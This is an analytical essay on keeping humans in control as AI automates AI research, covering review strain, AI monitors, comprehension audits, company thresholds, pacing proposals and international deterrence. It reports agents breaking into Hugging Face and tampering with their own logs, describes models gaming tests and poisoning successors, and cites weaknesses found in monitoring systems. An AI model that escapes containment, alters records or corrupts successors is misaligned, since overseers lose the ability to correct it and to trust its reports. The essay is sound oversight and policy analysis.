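Oversight here means understanding the research and using that understanding to control it, for instance by looking for errors in AI-written code. A company may oversee its research less thoroughly than its staff and tools allow, because checking takes time and money.

Suppose a company's code and experiments need 1,000 hours of careful checking a week, and its staff do 900, which leaves 100 hours undone. AI then increases the amount of work fivefold, so it needs 5,000 hours of checking. Researchers no longer write code, so they double their checking to 1,800 hours, but that still leaves 3,200 hours undone. If the AI also became reliable enough that each piece of work needed only a third as much checking, the total would fall to about 1,670 hours, and staff could do all of it.

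| Change at the company | Oversight needed | Oversight achieved |
|---|---|---|
| AI produces more work | Rises, unless AI makes far fewer errors | Rises if researchers use the time they save for checking |
| Fewer researchers know the work first-hand | Little direct effect | Falls |
| AI checks AI | Rises a little, because people must also check the checker | Rises if the checker is reliable, falls if people trust a bad one |
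| A misaligned system helps build its successor | Rises | Falls if the system also weakens the tests |
| Less time passes between generations | Rises if each step is also larger | Falls, because people learn less from each system |

### More work and less first-hand knowledge

Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck because its staff now produce much more code with AI. Bodkin and colleagues found signs of the same strain in open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of the early-2024 rate for changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Reviewers seem to have written roughly as many comments as before, spread over nearly three times as much code.

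About 80% of the changes without detectable AI use still received a formal human review, the same share as in early 2024. A company that counted only reviews would have missed the decline in comments. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, though, because automated reviewers may now raise the trivial points that people used to raise. Open-source projects may also differ from the leading companies.

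Researchers who stop doing hands-on work may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Bodkin and colleagues quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are anecdotes, but they fit a July 2025 expert workshop's prediction, quoted in Clark's *Import AI 443* (2026), that human oversight of AI research "would likely decline" as AI did more of it.

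An AI agent makes choices that its user never specified, such as which data to leave out of an experiment, and the user may not know there was a choice to make. This makes relying on an agent different from relying on a modern programming language, which, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out, lets people write complex software without writing low-level instructions. Programmers gave up detailed knowledge of those instructions without losing control, because the program that translates their code follows fixed rules and rarely makes errors.

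### AI checking AI

Automated checking is probably the best hope of closing the gap, since AI can read far more than people can. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them more closely than human employees would accept. Anthropic tested its automated code reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Expert engineers had missed those bugs, so the reviewer would have improved on human review, but it would still have missed about two-thirds of them.

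A checker helps much less if it has the same blind spots as the AI it checks. Suppose 1% of code changes contain a serious flaw and the checker misses a tenth of them, so 1 change in 1,000 gets through with a flaw. If half of the flaws fall into a blind spot that both systems share, the checker misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, and the figure rises to 5.5 in 1,000. People may not notice the difference, because automation bias makes them less likely to look for flaws in work that a usually reliable checker has approved.

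Chan, Winter and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem, and say recent systems have become harder to oversee. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), Rein and Kaufman found several weaknesses in the monitoring OpenAI used up to July 2026. Yet companies may already have few alternatives to using AI for oversight. A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues wrote that staff had "really no choice but to ask another astra" to read what GPT-6 Astra produced.

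### How a misaligned system could shape its successors

An AI system that helps with research can influence the next system through the training data it generates, the code it writes and the tests it designs. Suppose a model has learned to write programs that pass their tests without solving the underlying problem. Its developers ask it to write practice problems for the next model, along with the programs that score the answers. If its scoring programs also reward shortcuts, the next model will learn to take them. If the old model also helps design the final evaluation, the evaluation may miss the fault. This could happen without any intention to deceive, but a system deliberately pursuing its own aims could do the same thing more carefully. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could deliberately "poison" their successors in this way.

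Whether such a fault spreads or dies out can depend on a modest difference in how much of it people remove in each generation. For example, a hypothetical fault might affect 0.1% of a model's work and double with each generation if nobody intervened. If people remove 40% of it each time, it grows by a fifth per generation and affects about 0.6% of the work after ten generations. If they remove 60%, it shrinks to about 0.01% over the same period.

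Anthropic thinks it possible either that rare misalignment in today's models could compound until people lose control, or that the models could discover better ways to align their successors. It adds that people might be unable to build the tools needed to tell which is happening.

Chan, Winter and colleagues give a real example of agents escaping containment, but none of a corrupted successor. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done, and logs make AI easier to oversee only if the agents cannot change them.

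### Less time to learn from each generation

People discover many of an AI system's faults only by using it. Suppose a fault takes three months to discover. A company that builds a new generation every six months can correct the fault before training the next one. If the company builds one every month, the faulty system may have helped to build two or three successors before anyone notices. The company would then have to work out which successors inherited the fault, and might have to retrain them all.

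Progress can speed up without new generations of AI systems arriving more often. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled would also fit larger improvements at the old intervals. Larger improvements cause a different problem, because people can then learn less about the next system from their experience with the current one. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that each decision to build a new model would carry higher stakes, while time pressure could make the people deciding more careless.

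### What comprehension audits would measure

AI companies have started to publish figures on automation and oversight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, for example, covers how much research AI does and how well people can oversee and intervene in what agents do. According to Bodkin and colleagues, none of the published figures measures whether staff understand the work. To measure this, they propose comprehension audits, in which researchers explain their work to independent auditors without AI's help.

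The auditors would pick a piece of work, such as a finished experiment or a change to the training method, and study it before telling the people responsible. They would then question those people at short notice, in a meeting much like a thesis defence. At least one person would have to answer adequately on each important aspect. The team would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the reasons for its own decisions, and to know the results well. It would not have to explain why the model behaves as it does, because researchers' understanding of that is still so limited.

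A team could pass, pass with conditions or fail. After a failure, the company would have to pause any release, internal or external, that depended on the work until the team had filled the gaps in its knowledge. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything. To discourage cheating and scapegoating, failures would not count against individuals in performance reviews.

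The auditors would need only a sample to detect a widespread problem:

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − failure rate)^(number of audits)

If 25% of a company's work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, that chance drops to 58%, and it takes 90 audits to reach 99%. For rarer problems, auditors would do better to look where there are warning signs, such as large changes that nobody commented on.

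Audits of this kind would test whether people are able to oversee the work, but not whether they did. They are also a weak defence against corrupted successors. An audit could reveal that nobody knows why an agent chose certain training data, but a team that understands its training method perfectly can still produce a misaligned model.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest measuring the gap more directly by counting the defects that later turn up in AI-produced work and comparing the counts by how closely people had checked the work. This method is slow and misses defects that nobody finds. Comprehension audits could give an earlier warning, and they include a rule for when to stop. But no company has tried them, and Bodkin and colleagues concede that the audits' grading standards are immature and that competition could lead companies to weaken them.

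### Is losing control the default?

Hendrycks and colleagues think people would very likely lose control of an intelligence recursion that ran at full speed, because current safeguards are only partly reliable and nobody can safely test the later stages in advance.

Both premises are reasonable, but they do not by themselves make a loss of control highly likely. That also depends on how often the safeguards fail, how many generations there are and whether people can recover from a failure. Suppose there are 20 generations and any failure is permanent:

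| Chance that safeguards hold in each generation | Chance that people keep control through all 20 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, or whether the safeguards would get better or worse along the way. A company could improve its chances by stopping after each generation to study the new system in isolation, but it would then no longer be running at full speed. The claim is therefore best read as a warning against automating research at full speed, without these pauses.

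The main counterargument is that automated research would speed up safety work too. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing.

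This is good evidence that AI can speed up some safety research. But people chose the problem and how to score it, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure. For example, if a model hides its misbehaviour, a failed safety method can look like a successful one. Researchers would then lack the kind of clear score that Anthropic's agents had to improve.

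Safety work also has to be finished in time. Suppose that without AI, developing a new generation of AI would take 12 months, and so would the safety research it requires. If AI makes both ten times as fast, each takes about five weeks. If safety research becomes only three times as fast, it takes four months. The company must then either leave its new model unused for nearly three months or use it without the safeguards. So the reply works if safety research keeps pace, or if companies are willing to wait when it does not.

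### Where the two routes meet

Competition makes it hard for AI laboratories to wait. Staff at leading AI companies and the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence backed a 2026 statement, reproduced by Clark, warning that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to understand or control them. The statement adds that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. That pressure could weaken control inside the laboratories.

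Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described the steps by which companies adopt AI, and Bodkin and colleagues quote him as saying that Anthropic "is on step 3 and pushing toward 4". At the third step, automatic reviews do much of the checking, and people intervene only when something looks wrong. At the fourth, Claude starts most of the hundreds or thousands of agents at work. No one has to show that they understand the result at either step.

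Companies could next let AI choose what to research. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, and asked its models what they would have done instead. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, judged Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. These results do not justify letting AI set the direction of research. But if the 20% figure rose as well, a manager would have a sensible reason to hand over more of these decisions, and a company that refused might fall behind.

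Like the two delivery firms that dropped human review, each company gains from going faster, while much of the possible damage would fall on others. Governments may add to the pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that officials who believe a rival is about to win the AI race might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control.

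An AI company that delegates its research decisions to AI takes a wider risk than a bank that delegates its lending decisions, because the company could lose control of systems that banks, hospitals and armies will later use. Faster research also gives those institutions better AI sooner, which gives them more reason to delegate. The AI company's leaders could still order a pause, but they may not know when one is needed if they follow the research only through summaries written by AI.

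## Proposals for keeping people in control

Most proposals for keeping people in control would give someone the knowledge, time or authority to step in, or give an organisation a reason to keep someone who can. An AI company's leaders, for example, may not know when to pause their research, and a benefits official may not know which decision to overrule. Few of these proposals are fully in place.

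| Remedy | Step it interrupts | Main cost | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty of human oversight | An organisation uses AI decisions that nobody can overrule | Staff time and training | In EU law, with a delayed start |
| Liability | A firm drops checks because others bear the damage | Lawsuits, and less use of some helpful AI | Stronger for injuries than for hidden or slow harm |
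| Manual fallback | Staff lose the ability to take over | Practice time and spare staff | Some precedents, few of them about AI |
| Reporting and outside auditors | Research speeds up without outsiders noticing | Staff time and risk to trade secrets | Partial, and largely voluntary |
| Speed limits | A new model improves the next one before people understand it | Later benefits from AI | One company's 14-day experiment |
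| Pausing particular workloads | AI agents keep working while people investigate | Interrupted research | Proposed |
| Deterrence by sabotage | A rival country automates its AI research at full speed | Risk of war | Proposed |

### A legal duty to oversee

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output, reverse their decisions and stop them. The article also mentions automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

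These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament and the member states then backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

The act would help the housing benefit official with everything except time, because it sets no minimum time per case and no limit on decisions per overseer. If her office used AI for 10,000 decisions a day, she could have all the powers the law requires and still catch only about one error every 12 working days. The act also exempts military AI and does not list share trading as a high-risk use.

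### When the check is only nominal

Requiring a person to check an AI system's decisions can shift blame to that person without giving them more control over the system. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. American accident investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. The safety driver, who should have been watching the road, had been looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Bainbridge had warned in 1983 that even highly motivated people cannot watch an uneventful display for long.

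The legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly cannot perform the oversight these policies require, and that the policies help governments justify using flawed software. Green would require an agency to show in advance that its algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works.

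This would delay some useful systems, but it is a better rule than requiring a person to be present. An agency could test its overseers by planting errors. Anthropic did this in a coding study, where it inserted dangerous commands and testers stopped only 13.6% of them. If the benefits office got a similar result, the office would have to change the check or stop counting it as a safeguard.

Courts can also disregard human review that is only a formality. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, so a bank employee's signature on a loan refusal does not necessarily make the pro­cess a human decision.

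### Liability, practice and measurement

Liability changes the employer's incentives. In the example of the two delivery firms, each would keep human review if it had to pay for more than five-eighths of the damage it caused. The EU's revised product liability law, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, extends liability by treating software as a product and letting courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one too hard to prove. The law covers death, injury and damage to property or data, so a patient injured because of a faulty diagnostic program could claim under it. But it excludes purely financial losses, such as those of someone wrongly refused a loan.

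Liability is also weak against the largest disasters. If a company worth $50 billion causes $500 billion of damage, it can pay for at most a tenth. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants both liability and regulation. He argues that complying with AI laws should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that a federal law should leave American states free to set stricter safety rules in most areas.

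A company that has to pay for damage its AI causes still needs staff who can take over from the AI. The US Naval Academy dropped lessons in navigating by the stars in the late 1990s but brought them back in 2015, partly because an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. Few rules require similar practice where AI does the work. EU banks must have exit plans for critical technology suppliers, but a plan to switch from one supplier's AI to another's doesn't keep staff able to do the work themselves.

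A manual fallback can be limited to urgent decisions. The benefits office would need 105 officials to make all 10,000 daily decisions by hand, but only 11 if one in ten decisions could not wait. Those officials would have to decide real cases regularly to stay in practice, which would cost more than leaving the cases to AI and might produce more mistakes. People can't take over work they were never fast enough to do, such as high-frequency trading, so exchanges rely on automatic halts.

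Measures of human influence, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, could show whether that influence is eroding across a whole economy. They cost much less than keeping spare staff, but they don't interrupt the erosion unless someone is required to act on them. A government could, for example, require an independent review whenever AI made more than half of a ministry's decisions on benefits.

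Chan and colleagues also want governments to tell the public more about the AI they use, and to give citizens and civil society AI tools for detecting and contesting unlawful uses. This could help an applicant overturn an automated refusal, but the applicant would then depend on one AI system to challenge another.

### Seeing inside AI companies

To control automated AI research, people first need to know that it is happening. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to say how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's law closely, is due to take effect in January 2027.

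Under the EU's code of practice, developers should provide a safety report when they put a model on the market. A company could therefore use a model for its own research for months before the report was due.

A company could also comply with SB 53 without revealing what share of its research AI does. Chan and colleagues therefore propose standard reports to governments and auditors on:

- how far AI has automated the company's research and how fast its algorithms are improving;
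- how the company divides its research spending between staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers;
- where AI influences high-stakes research decisions, who oversees it and what has gone wrong.

The spending figures would help fill the biggest gap in estimates of r, because they would show how much progress comes from labour and how much from compute. The proposal also has support inside the industry, as OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder are among the paper's 22 authors.

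Companies could still leave out or misinterpret evidence, so the paper also suggests placing independent auditors inside some of them. American nuclear regulators already station inspectors at power plants, and bank supervisors work inside large banks.

Outside reviewers can find flaws in a company's assessment of its own risks. In a May 2026 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

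The reviews also show how much depends on the terms reviewers work under. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it did not do so or remove anything. METR had much more access for the assessment it published in November and was free to say when Anthropic had removed something important, but readers still did not get most of the best evidence.

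A government supervisor could read such evidence without publishing it, as bank supervisors do. This would protect trade secrets, though the public would have to trust the supervisor. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would be quicker.

### Company thresholds

Some AI companies have set thresholds for when automated research calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's threshold has two conditions, which Cotra summarises, and comes from a policy that took effect in July 2026. OpenAI's thresholds come from its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, and Google DeepMind's come from its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025.

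| Company | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Overall progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason |
| OpenAI, "High" | AI helps every researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | AI research is fully automated; one sign would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
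| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI makes progress substantially faster, for example twice the 2020–2024 rate |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

A doubled pace would meet Anthropic's first condition and match Google DeepMind's example, but fall well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's "Critical" threshold.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning they no longer registered improvements, according to Benzinga (2026). Brinsa reports that METR calculated from the private version of the report that one of the company's leading indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than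 two".

METR concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low. Anthropic later said in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress. Cotra argues, based on METR's November assessment, that Anthropic has already met that threshold.

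Cotra's reading is reasonable but uncertain, because METR found a speed-up well below 2x in some of its analyses. The dispute over whether AI caused 80% of the acceleration matters less here, since Anthropic's policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause.

A company using a threshold like this could also act too late. The confidence interval around METR's estimate of 1.9 started at 1.5. If the relative uncertainty stayed the same, the estimate would have to reach about 2.5 before the whole interval was above 2. A company that waited for that much certainty would probably have crossed its threshold some time before. Acting on a central estimate would be safer but would cause some false alarms.

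Companies also write and revise these thresholds themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Revisions can be improvements, but an outside body would have less of a stake in the outcome.

### Amodei's call to slow down

A threshold matters only if crossing it makes the company do something it would otherwise avoid. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. Amodei's two reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of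 damage.

He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. Now, he argued, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need help from governments, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
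3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including ways to check that everyone complies.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, particularly with the leading company in charge. An industry agreement could also protect the leaders from newer competitors, which is a good reason to have governments set the limits. But governments could abuse that power too, and Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule might let a government slow every company except its favourite.

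Anthropic's business plan conflicts with this. The company claims in its share-sale filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz also read the filing as saying that, apart from the outside evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. In June, the company had similarly said it would slow or pause only if rivals verifiably did the same, which Tom's Hardware thought was obviously not going to happen.

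### Speed limits and pauses

In November, Anthropic went slightly further on its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation and announces voluntary steps. The company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, according to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

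A waiting period sets a minimum time between generations of models. Even if training took no time, a company could go through at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait, about 6 with a 60-day wait and 4 with a 90-day wait. That would rule out the infinite growth that some equations predict, but each generation could still be a very large improvement. The rule would hardly affect a company that released a new model every six months. A company that released one every month would have to slow down or use older models for much of its research.

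Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's 14-day wait for each model generation hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. The waits would then add up to only 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases, because the previous model could continue the research during each wait.

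Two weeks would also be too short to find many faults. If a fault typically took three months of use to discover, a 90-day wait would give researchers a fair chance of finding it before the model helped build its successor. The 14-day wait would be more useful as a test of whether such a rule is workable.

Chan and colleagues suggest a more direct speed limit, which would cap how much capabilities may grow in a given period. Suppose the limit were 20 points a year on a combined benchmark score, and a company's new model gained 15 points in six months. The company would have to wait another three months before using it. Unlike a fixed wait, this rule would delay a large improvement longer than a small one. But the rule needs a score that companies cannot manipulate, and Anthropic's saturated tests show how quickly a measure can stop working. Lorica also asks what should count as AI-driven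 self-improvement.

An option to pause particular workloads would cost much less, because the authorities would use it only in an emergency. Chan and colleagues propose that governments, AI companies and data centre operators prepare procedures for such a pause. An operator could then stop a suspicious group of research agents while the company's other models continued to serve hospitals and banks.

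The operator would have to know which chips were running the agents, and the agents would have to be unable to interfere with the pause. Interference is a serious concern because OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own records. Another of the paper's proposals is to run the most sensitive research on networks with no outside connection. This would make it harder for agents to escape before the pause took effect, but it would also make the work slower and less convenient.

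### Deterrence by sabotage

None of these rules binds a rival country. Hendrycks and colleagues propose to address this with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to use superintelligence to control the world, or risked losing control of the superintelligence, others would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. If every government expected this response, none would gain by racing ahead.

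The proposal does not require countries to trust each other, and large data centres are hard to hide. Under the proposal, countries would make their intentions clear, so that a limited act of sabotage does not start a war, and would build data centres far from cities.

Critics such as the RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. Unlike a nuclear attack, a software intelligence explosion could begin in existing data centres with few outward signs. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic with the company's help and still could not narrow its estimate of the speed-up much. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less, so it might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

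Sabotaging another country's AI projects may not delay them for long, because a country that lost a data centre could still have copies of its models and algorithms elsewhere. The threat of sabotage could also make governments hide their projects, which would hamper the outside auditing that other proposals rely on. As a last resort, the threat might discourage the most reckless projects, but it is a poor substitute for an agreement that countries can verify.

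### What the United States and China have agreed

The two countries are a long way from such an agreement. The channel for AI incidents that they agreed to set up in September 2026 could help if, for example, an American company's agents broke into a Chinese bank without anyone having told them to. Beijing might mistake this for an attack by the American government. American officials could quickly call to explain what had happened, and the two sides could work together to stop the agents. The channel would make accidental war less likely and would require little of either country, but it would not slow anyone's research.

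Chan and colleagues suggest that countries also agree on norms for reporting early signs of an intelligence explosion. Reporting these signs would be much harder than reporting a break-in, because a government would have to tell its main rival that its own AI research was speeding up. The rival might respond by racing faster, and would have no good way to check the reported figures. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to fund research on verification now, so that the tools are ready in time.
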